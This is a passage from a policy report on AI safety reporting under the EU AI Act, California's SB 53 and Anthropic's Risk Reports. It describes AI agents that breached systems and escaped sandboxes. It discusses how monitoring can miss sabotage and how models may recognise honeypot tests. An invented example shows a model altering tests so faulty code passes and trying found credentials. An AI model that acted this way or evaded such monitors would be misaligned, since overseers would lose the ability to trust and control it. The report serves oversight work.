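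The initial report must give the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company has done in response, and anything it recommends that the authorities do. The company then updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. If the company doesn't yet know something, it says so in the report. This is close to the two-stage system that Arnold and Llerena want for American incident reports.

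In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* emphasises that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance should make companies a little more willing to report doubtful cases, but it does not stop the Commission from investigating what they disclose.

The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that a breach with little measurable damage is not a serious incident under the Act. The AI Office could answer that a breach exposing personal data infringes rights that EU law protects, or that a costly one seriously harms property. The AI Office's first argument might well succeed for the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents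 obtained some private data.

OpenAI did report that breach to the Commission. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported their incidents before the public knew about them. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly the day after it discovered its role, so it must have told the Commission within about a day, well inside the Code's five-day limit.

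OpenAI has not reported every incident involving its agents. In September, independent security researchers revealed that the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had also not reported its agents' hijacking of the German website.

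Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, the narrow reading is defensible, because harmless use of a public registry is not a serious breach. But the Code requires a report when a company suspects such a breach with reasonable likelihood, and outside researchers' evidence of an attempted attack would seem to be grounds for suspicion. The attempt might still have been only a near miss, which companies don't have to report separately. They must include any relevant patterns of near misses in a report on a serious incident, and a near miss can also require an update to the Model Report. However, there would be nothing to update if the model had never been released and had no Model Report.

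### Models that never reach the market

The Hugging Face breach involved a research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use, and the Act may not cover such models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before then. The Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but do not create duties, add that the obligations should not apply to "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

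Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, read the law this way. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes their view that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They were arguing for new legislation, so they had a reason to emphasise gaps, but Benifei knows the text well and might have been expected to defend its scope.

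The argument for coverage relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. The recitals also call for appropriate measures throughout a model's lifecycle. Samwald and colleagues based the Code on this reading. Signatories must consider the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and the Code defines "use" to include the company's own. Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, which would mean little if the promise applied only from release.

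The Code cannot extend the Act, however, because it is only a way of showing compliance with it. One interpretation that fits most of the text is that the duties apply during a model's development if the company later releases it, but do not cover a model that is never released. The Code's recital refers to development "before and after a model has been placed on the market", which seems to presuppose that the model will be released.

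This compromise is difficult to apply, because a company that starts using a model internally may not have decided whether to release it. The exception for internal processes adds another difficulty. A model that runs part of a commercial product is probably essential to providing it, but one that only designs experiments for the company's researchers probably is not, even though a company may never release such a model.

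The Commission rejects the claim that the AI Act does not cover testing. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control "that affects the EU's internal market". His examples included cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse.

The text offers some support for this. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents did reach a real company. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, done to gather data, and an agent that accidentally escapes from a sandbox hardly fits that definition. The Commission has a better argument based on the exclusion's purpose, which seems to be to protect experiments that stay inside the laboratory.

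OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed that models reached real systems during tests, and legal experts now question how far the Commission's powers extend (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Lawyers also contest the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these disputes, and no case appears to have reached it.

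Even if the Commission is right, its position is more useful for incident reports than for Model Reports. Regnier's test requires a loss of control with effects in the EU. If an unreleased model quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research in San Francisco, there might be no effects in the EU for months, and the AI Office would have no clear right to a report. The periodic summaries required in California and the states that copied it are designed to cover this kind of risk.

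### What the Commission can do with a report

The AI Office does not approve models before release, and a company does not have to wait for an answer after submitting its Model Report. If officials find the report unconvincing, they can use powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Officials would normally begin by asking for more information. Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and any other information it needs to check a provider's compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a Model Report claimed a five-point safety margin was adequate, the AI Office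 could ask for the full test results and the internal analysis behind the claim. The Code makes this easier by requiring signatories to keep detailed records of their evaluations and key decisions.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. None of the three state laws expressly authorizes officials to test a model.

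Access may be harder to get in practice. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official said this could happen again. The negotiations did not test Article 92, but a company facing the same restrictions might be unable to obey an order from Brussels without breaking American law.

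Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to come into compliance, or to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These market measures are much less useful against a model that the provider has never put on the market, because a recall cannot remove a model from the provider's own computers.

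The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

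### The first requests

The Commission used the new powers within weeks. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August, so 24 August is more likely.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside and how they monitor models after release. The Code already requires a signatory's Model Report to cover much of this. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the requests to every provider, because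 it had been in close contact with some for months. She did not mention internal use when describing the requests.

Most of the "more than 30" requests often mentioned in news reports were apparently not about safety. Euractiv and Mondaq both link that figure to questions about copyright and training data. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission has not published how many companies received them.

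It is also unclear how much pressure the letters put on companies. They were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company if it still does not respond. By that account, a company could gain some time by ignoring the first letter, though this would be unlikely to reassure the Commission. A false answer is riskier, because the Commission can fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

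The Commission publicly increased the pressure on providers in September, when a spokesperson said it was high time for them to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, and was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The test environments would make it less dependent on Model Reports, which consist mostly of the company's own evidence.

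In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of the article, the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluations and model monitoring, much the same subjects as in August, so they may have been new requests about the incidents or the August requests with the recipients now named. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes that the Commission had previously confirmed its requests without naming any company.

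A request for information is a preliminary step, although some headlines called this one an investigation. Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no sanction. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine.

### Confidentiality and foreign governments

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets and other confidential business information private, and to protect public and national security. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The Code confirms that these rules apply to everything signatories submit under the safety chapter.

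The reports are less strictly confidential than in California, where the public-records law does not apply to them. People can ask the Commission for documents under the EU's general rules on public access. Officials can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, but they may have to consider whether an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A journalist probably could not obtain a full Model Report this way, but the Commission would find it harder to refuse a request for the number of reports it has received.

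Article 78 also preserves the authorities' ability to exchange information and issue warnings. If an incident report revealed a weakness in widely used software, the AI Office could alert national authorities and probably the companies at risk, as long as it protected the developer's secrets.

Sharing outside the EU is more restricted. The Commission and member states may give confidential information to regulatory authorities in other countries when necessary, but only if an agreement with those authorities guarantees adequate confidentiality. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office to use what it learns from companies to play a larger part in international discussions, while respecting trade secrets and security. The Office could share general lessons from Model Reports fairly freely, but not the reports themselves.

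The words "regulatory authorities" may exclude some of the most useful partners. The UK's AI Security Institute has more experience testing frontier models than most regulators, but the chairs observed that it has no regulation to enforce. California's OES does not enforce SB 53, so it might not count either. The Commission could interpret the phrase broadly, but it would still need a confidentiality agreement with each office before sending it a Model Report.

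## Two proposals for what an internal-use report should contain

None of the three state laws lists what a summary of risk from internal use must contain. Two groups of researchers published proposals in 2026 to fill this gap. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote a template for the whole report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 questions for a company to answer about the models it uses internally and discusses what the company would risk by answering them.

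Delaney and colleagues propose a "safety case", a structured argument that the company's internal use is acceptably safe. Charnock and colleagues ask mainly for facts and leave more of the judgment to the reader.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues focus on two threats. A model might misbehave on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying its own weights out of the company. An employee or contractor might steal an internal model, tamper with it or use it to cause a catastrophe. For each threat, the company would assess means, motive and opportunity, a scheme that Delaney and colleagues take from METR's work. They deliberately leave out ordinary failures, such as a model writing faulty code because the task is too hard.

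**Means** are the ability to do harm, including without being noticed. For a model, one indicator is the share of programming tasks in the company's codebase that it can complete. Another is how much of its reasoning it does in readable text, because people can monitor text more easily than hidden calculations. For insiders, the company would measure how much more its internal model helps with building a weapon than a publicly available model does.

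**Motive** is the inclination to do harm. Companies can test a model with "honeypots", situations in which it seems to have an unwatched chance to act against the company's interests. They would also report misbehaviour that staff notice in everyday use. Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for this, so that companies don't miss early warning signs. Evidence about employees' motives is more limited and includes background checks, breaches of security rules and the number of people the company has flagged as possible risks.

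**Opportunity** is the chance to succeed without being caught. The company would report how much model-written code enters its production systems without human review, and how well its safeguards performed in its own tests. It would also report roughly how many people have each level of access, including access to versions without the usual safety filters.

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on limited means to fail first, because models keep improving. Arguments based on limited opportunity can last longer if the company keeps testing its controls, but they weaken once models are better than people at finding security flaws in software. In the long run, companies will probably have to rely most on motive, which is especially hard to measure because a model may only pretend to share its developer's aims. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask for evidence on all three, so that the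 whole argument does not fail when one part does.

An outside evaluator, METR, has already used the scheme in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. An official reading the report would learn that the companies' safety depended partly on their agents' limited abilities, and that METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

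The template requires a company to show only that internal use adds little to the risk from AI systems already available to the public. This is a sensible way to focus on what is new about an internal model, but it doesn't quite match SB 53. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company is not excused just because an equally dangerous chatbot is already public. A company using the template in California would have to address the total risk as well as the increase.

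### When a new report is due

The first question in the decision tree in Delaney and colleagues' paper is whether an internal system is riskier than anything the developer has released. It might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or was trained with a new method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If it is no riskier, the developer only has to do what the law already requires. Adding one tool or fixing a bug does not count as creating a new system.

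For a riskier system, the company then asks whether its previous safety case still holds. The company needs a new report if the means, motive or opportunity for harm has increased, or if a significant and unforeseen incident has occurred. It has 14 days to send a comprehensive update, or a shorter one if only part of the argument has failed. A company with no previous safety case has to write one.

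If the old argument still holds and three months have passed since the last report, the company sends a routine report, which may be much like the previous one.

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. If the 14 days ran from that date, its report would have been due on 10 March, four weeks before it announced the model. However, the paper does not specify when the 14 days begin. A company could try to count from the day it finished assessing the model, when staff might already have been using it for weeks.

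The start of the tree also has a gap. Delaney and colleagues treat wider access as one of the things that make internal use distinctive, but leave it out of their examples of what makes a system riskier. A company could take a model it had already released, give it broad access to the company's training code, and argue that the system was no riskier than before.

Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by covering any model that performs "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models, whether or not the public can also use it. They also want companies to report new privileged uses even when the existing safety case seems to cover them. Their definition works better for a released model that helps to build its successor, but Delaney and colleagues' rule works better for a dangerous unreleased model that staff rarely use for important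 work, because an insider could still steal it.

Both papers propose a report about every three months, and an earlier one after an important change. Charnock and colleagues do not set a number of days for the earlier report, and they leave the definition of a "significant change" to future work.

### What the 15 questions would reveal

Charnock and colleagues divide their questions into four categories. The table gives an example from each, with the main benefit and risk of answering.

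| Category | Example question | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Officials can follow progress inside the company | Competitors learn its research strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | How long do models work without human direction? | Officials can judge how serious an accident might be | The company reveals its working methods and may attract criticism |
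| Safety mitigations | How has the company tested its safeguards? | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or misbehaving models may find them too |
| Governance | Who has access, and which uses are prohibited? | Officials can see whether the company has prepared for likely dangers | The company may expose poor internal procedures |

They argue that companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. Companies already publish some of this information. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has disclosed that staff reported an average fourfold increase in productivity from Mythos Preview. Sharing more detail can also improve a company's defences. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several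 new weaknesses.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator may still find a company's practices inadequate, but argue that the company can then fix the problem before it causes an incident. That gives the public a good reason to want the report, but it may not persuade a company that expects to be fined.

Since answering every question would be a burden, they suggest starting with four:

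- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- what safeguards it has for internal models;
- what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

The last question is especially useful because mistakes or sabotage in the training pipeline can affect the next model. It also requires a number, which makes it harder for a company to answer with reassuring generalities. But a company could answer all four questions without disclosing any incidents. Delaney and colleagues explicitly ask for incidents, and their reporting standards make selective answers more difficult. A company would have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain why it left out any of the suggested evidence. Delaney and colleagues cite METR's evaluation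 of GPT-5, in which METR said the model's limited abilities made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

### The confidential annex

Delaney and colleagues would put all material on insider threats in their confidential annex, including how the company grants access, what it monitors and how it vets its staff. The paper compares this with penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a company's systems. Companies rarely publish the results of these tests.

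Even in California, where the whole summary is confidential, a separate annex would let OES restrict the most sensitive pages to fewer people, and the company could publish a summary of the rest. New York's office could also forward the main report to another agency without the annex.

Separating the material by threat has a drawback. The same monitoring system may be meant to catch both dishonest employees and misbehaving models, and a detailed description of it in the main report would help either evade it. Delaney and colleagues recognise that AI systems might read what companies report, and want companies to consider this when deciding what to redact. Charnock and colleagues instead distinguish between how a company trains its models to behave well, which it can usually describe safely, and the specific safeguards that catch violations. A company could combine the two approaches by moving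 detailed descriptions of its monitoring into the annex, whichever threat the monitoring addresses.

### A new model in the middle of a quarter

*All the companies, models, events and figures in this example are invented.*

A large frontier developer with 1,400 staff files with OES on the last day of each quarter. Its report of 31 March 2027 covered Model A, its most capable product. The company argued mainly that Model A was not good enough at long programming tasks to sabotage its research. On Monday 10 May, staff begin using a more capable system, Model B, which has no release date. By 20 May the company has collected these figures:

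| Invented figures | Model A, January to March | Model B, 10 to 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed out of 200 from the company's codebase | 82 (41%) | 126 (63%) |
| Staff with ordinary access | 1,100 | 320 |
| Staff with access to a version without the usual safety filters | 15 | 25 |
| Longest run without human direction | 2 hours | 11 hours |
| Changes the model wrote to training code | 60 | 190 |
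| Changes among these that no person reviewed | 3 (5%) | 38 (20%) |
| Staged misbehaviour that monitoring caught | 48 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Worrying incidents in ordinary use | 1 | 3 |

In two of its three incidents, Model B altered a test so that faulty code would pass. In the other, it tried to use login details it had found in a file, but the company's access controls stopped it.

Model B is more capable than anything the company has released, so the decision tree covers it. The March safety case depended on Model A's limited abilities, but Model B completes about 50% more tasks, so the argument has largely failed. The company has until 24 May to send a comprehensive report, counting from the start of internal use.

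On 3 June the company gives Model B a new search tool, a minor change that can wait for the next routine report. On 10 June it starts using Model B to generate training data for a successor. If the May report already covered the risks of such work, Delaney and colleagues' tree does not require another report, but Charnock and colleagues would want one because this is a new privileged use. Under the tree, the next routine report would be due on 24 August, three months after the last one. The company's schedule with OES still requires a filing on 30 June, which could be largely the May report with updated figures.

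The company could ignore both proposals and send OES only this on 30 June: "We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models this quarter, including one new model. We concluded that our safeguards keep the risk low." Those two sentences might satisfy SB 53, unless a court found that leaving out the incidents made them misleading. They would also reach the state 37 days later than the May report.

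The May report would need a new argument. The company might accept that Model B has the means to sabotage some of the company's research, but argue that it lacks the opportunity because people review most of its changes and monitoring catches most misbehaviour. The report would then have to present the strongest objections, which are that nobody reviewed 38 changes to the training code and that monitoring missed four of the 50 staged attempts. Because 50 is a small sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 81 to 97 percent. The access figures would go in the annex.

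An official could ask what the 38 changes did and why more people have unfiltered access to the more capable model. The company may have good answers. But an official who received only the two-sentence summary would not know about the unreviewed changes, the access figures or the incidents.

### Figures that are hard to compare

Several of the suggested indicators depend on definitions that companies could choose for themselves. Delaney and colleagues admit that the share of programming tasks a model can complete is hard to measure, because companies have to decide how to count tasks and how much human help is too much. If Model B in the invented example had completed another 22 tasks after an engineer gave it a hint, counting those would raise its score from 63 to 74 percent.

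Surveys of staff have the same problem. A "fourfold" increase in productivity could mean that an employee finishes the same project in a quarter of the time or can run four projects at once. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to pay attention to how they word the questions and whom they ask. The phrase "reviewed by a human expert" is also unclear, since a review could take an hour or ten seconds.

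These figures are more reliable for tracking one company over time, if its definitions stay the same. Comparing companies is harder because each has its own codebase. Public benchmarks solve that problem, but they are less informative about what a model can do with the access it has inside the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and long software tasks, but note that the most capable models may soon score too highly for the results to be useful.

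Standard templates would help, and Delaney and colleagues encourage regulators or industry groups to write them. A regulator may also be freer to make comparisons than an outside evaluator that depends on companies' cooperation. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its pilot and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with them had affected its judgments.

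### Tests that a model may recognise

A good result in a honeypot test means little if the model recognised the test. Suppose the company in the example runs 200 honeypot tests on Model B, and it behaves well in all of them. If the tests resembled its ordinary work, that result would make a misbehaviour rate above about 1.5 percent unlikely. But if Model B recognised 120 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 80 would be informative, and the true rate could be as high as 3.7 percent. If it recognised all 200, the company would have learned nothing about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test.

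Both papers ask companies to report how well their models can distinguish tests from real use. Delaney and colleagues count this ability as part of a model's means, because a model that recognises tests can hide how it would behave outside them. But measuring the ability requires another test, and the model's output may not show everything it has detected.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says it put little weight on benchmarks of models' inclination to misbehave or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It also considered incidents described in system cards or reported privately by companies, and cheating in its own evaluations. Some apparently successful runs on long tasks turned out to involve cheating, so a capability score can be too high as well as too low. The company in the example should therefore check Model B's 126 successes for cheating before reporting them.

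This evidence supports asking companies to report everyday incidents, with a low threshold for including them. But the number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. An increase from one to three might mean that Model B behaves worse than Model A, or that staff watched it more closely because it was new. Officials could not tell which without knowing how the company found the incidents.

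### Cost, and no duty to follow either paper

Charnock and colleagues do not estimate what their proposal would cost. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse material the company already produces for model releases. Delaney and colleagues would let companies refer to recent test results instead of repeating expensive studies, and would expect longer reports only after larger changes.

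The number of reports could still grow quickly. A company that began using a significantly riskier model every three weeks would have to write about 17 reports a year instead of four. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that frequent changes could encourage companies to rush. A company could also reduce the work by deciding that most of its changes were minor, and officials would struggle to challenge that decision without knowing what had changed. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the money is probably less of a problem than the time its safety staff would spend writing the reports.

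The larger obstacle is that no law requires companies to follow either paper. Delaney and colleagues say that some of their recommendations go beyond the legal minimum. Charnock and colleagues worry that companies might treat a published standard as a ceiling. But two sentences may be enough to satisfy the law, so reports that met such a standard and went no further would still be a considerable improvement.

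A company could bind itself to the 14-day rule by writing it into its published framework, but the risk of a penalty for missing a deadline would probably deter most companies from doing so.

New York's office could make parts of either proposal compulsory by regulation. California might achieve a similar result through verification. Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for recommendations on having independent organisations set or approve standards for verifying the risk assessments that companies file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Anyone verifying an assessment would need to see the evidence and reasoning that a two-sentence summary leaves out.

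## Public documents and private filings compared

California requires more of the documents large developers publish than of the summaries they file privately. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office gets a long report on each new model, while the public gets a short summary or, in some cases, nothing. The table leaves out incident reports, which are confidential in both places. Its EU columns follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, so they apply only to companies that have signed that chapter.

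| | California, published | California, private | EU Code, published | EU Code, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety framework; transparency report | Internal-use summary | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports | Full framework and Model Reports |
| Readers | Anyone | Officials with a specific need to know | Anyone | AI Office |
| Trigger | Framework: yearly review, material changes. Transparency report: release of a new or substantially modified model | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Need to assess or reduce systemic risk | Framework: approval. Model Report: release, then updates |
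| Required contents | Company's approach to ten subjects; summaries of risk assessments and their results | None listed | High-level results and safeguards | Test results, sample outputs, safeguards, reasons for accepting the risk |
| Unreleased models | In the framework only | Yes | No Model Report to summarise | In the framework; no separate Model Report |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws; company must explain them | No rule | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards; no duty to explain | Only what national security law requires |
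| Retention | Unredacted text for five years | No rule | No separate rule | Supporting documentation for at least ten years after release |
| Who can contest a false statement | Anyone can complain; only the Attorney General can sue | Officials and employees can raise it; only the Attorney General can sue | Anyone can complain; the Commission enforces | AI Office; the Commission enforces |

### What the public can read

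The framework published under California law must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds a company uses to identify dangerous models, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased weights. The transparency report covers a single model. In it, every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarise their risk assessments. California lets developers put this information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

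California does not require a transparency report for a model that a company does not release outside the company, so the company does not have to publish its findings from assessing that model.

Companies must keep the full text of any public document they redact, which would let a court check later whether they explained the redactions truthfully. This rule does not apply to private summaries, so a company could summarise an assessment for OES and then delete the assessment.

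Signatories to the EU Code have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code sets no clearer test, so a company might argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full report. That would be hard to defend for a widely used model, because independent researchers often find problems that the developer missed. The Code also lets a company skip the public summary of a Model Report if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Companies don't have to mark what they remove from a summary, so a reader may not know that anything is missing. The AI Office can find out by comparing the summary with the full report.

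California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers both public and private documents. Anyone can check a public document and complain to the Attorney General, but only the officials who read a private summary and employees who know the facts are likely to recognise a false statement in it. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

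### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes more about its internal use of models than California or the EU requires. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it adopted voluntarily. A system card covers one model, but the *Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff could use. Anthropic expected to publish a new edition every three to six months.

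Anthropic publicly disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was writing code and generating data throughout the company, sometimes without a human operator. The company examined eight ways a model might commit sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and described how it monitored its systems. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It removed one entire appendix, including its title, from the public version.

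The Risk Report differs in scope from an SB 53 summary. Anthropic wrote that it had not designed the report to meet every regulatory requirement and would use separate documents where the law required something else. The report also uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats, far above SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The February edition covered sabotage, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic had assessed whether internal use could lead to a $2 billion cyberattack, it would have had to summarise that assessment for OES, even if the subject did not belong in a Risk Report.

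The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included notes on unreleased models and a section on the review a model goes through before internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the model was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's top model, and had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to tell the public any of this, because it had not released the model.

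Anthropic also corrected its February report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on the models. Anthropic had not considered those platforms when it rated the risk very low in February, and it now raised the rating to low. It searched for misuse with another Claude model, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Staff read the 62 that came from neither the company's own teams nor deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because Anthropic published these details as well as its conclusion, readers can object that the search relied on a model to notice dangerous conversations.

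A confidential filing in February would probably have had the same gap, because the company had not thought to look there.

### What Anthropic withheld, and who read it

In another 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it redacted text if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The August redactions included details of how its monitoring could fail. In the public version, Anthropic disclosed that monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. But according to the personal blog ai.rud.is (2026), it withheld the specifics to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. This precaution is sensible because the models Anthropic monitors may learn from what it publishes.

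The removal of one entire incident is harder to assess. Anthropic had given a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's output, which Anthropic published, described this incident as among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models and suggested publishing a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticism fair, The Next Web reports. A 24-minute review by one of the company's own models is weak assurance, but this one alerted the public to an important omission.

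Anthropic lets its technical staff and some outside reviewers read redacted passages, and asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. METR has reviewed several of these reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted text of a separate February report on Opus 4.6 and described the redactions in the published review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the Risk Report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 was far from automating research, but METR pointed out that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model.

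Anthropic has also kept some control over what its reviewers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But it thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and the public would not have heard about this disagreement if the review had been confidential.

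The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can also request an outside review. The newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August edition.

A confidential filing could give OES the missing incident, the redacted appendix and the weaknesses in monitoring. It could also arrive sooner, since the February and August editions came out six months apart and the August edition described the situation as it was a month before publication. But SB 53 does not require this level of detail. Anthropic could probably comply by sending the state something shorter than the document on its website, in which case California might know less about Anthropic's internal models than METR does.

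Anthropic could also stop publishing Risk Reports, which it requires of itself under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, says this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If he is right, Anthropic could drop the Risk Reports without breaching the framework that California enforces. But while it publishes them, it cannot lawfully mislead readers about catastrophic risk, because that ban also covers voluntary documents.

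### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group had compared the release with OpenAI's published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

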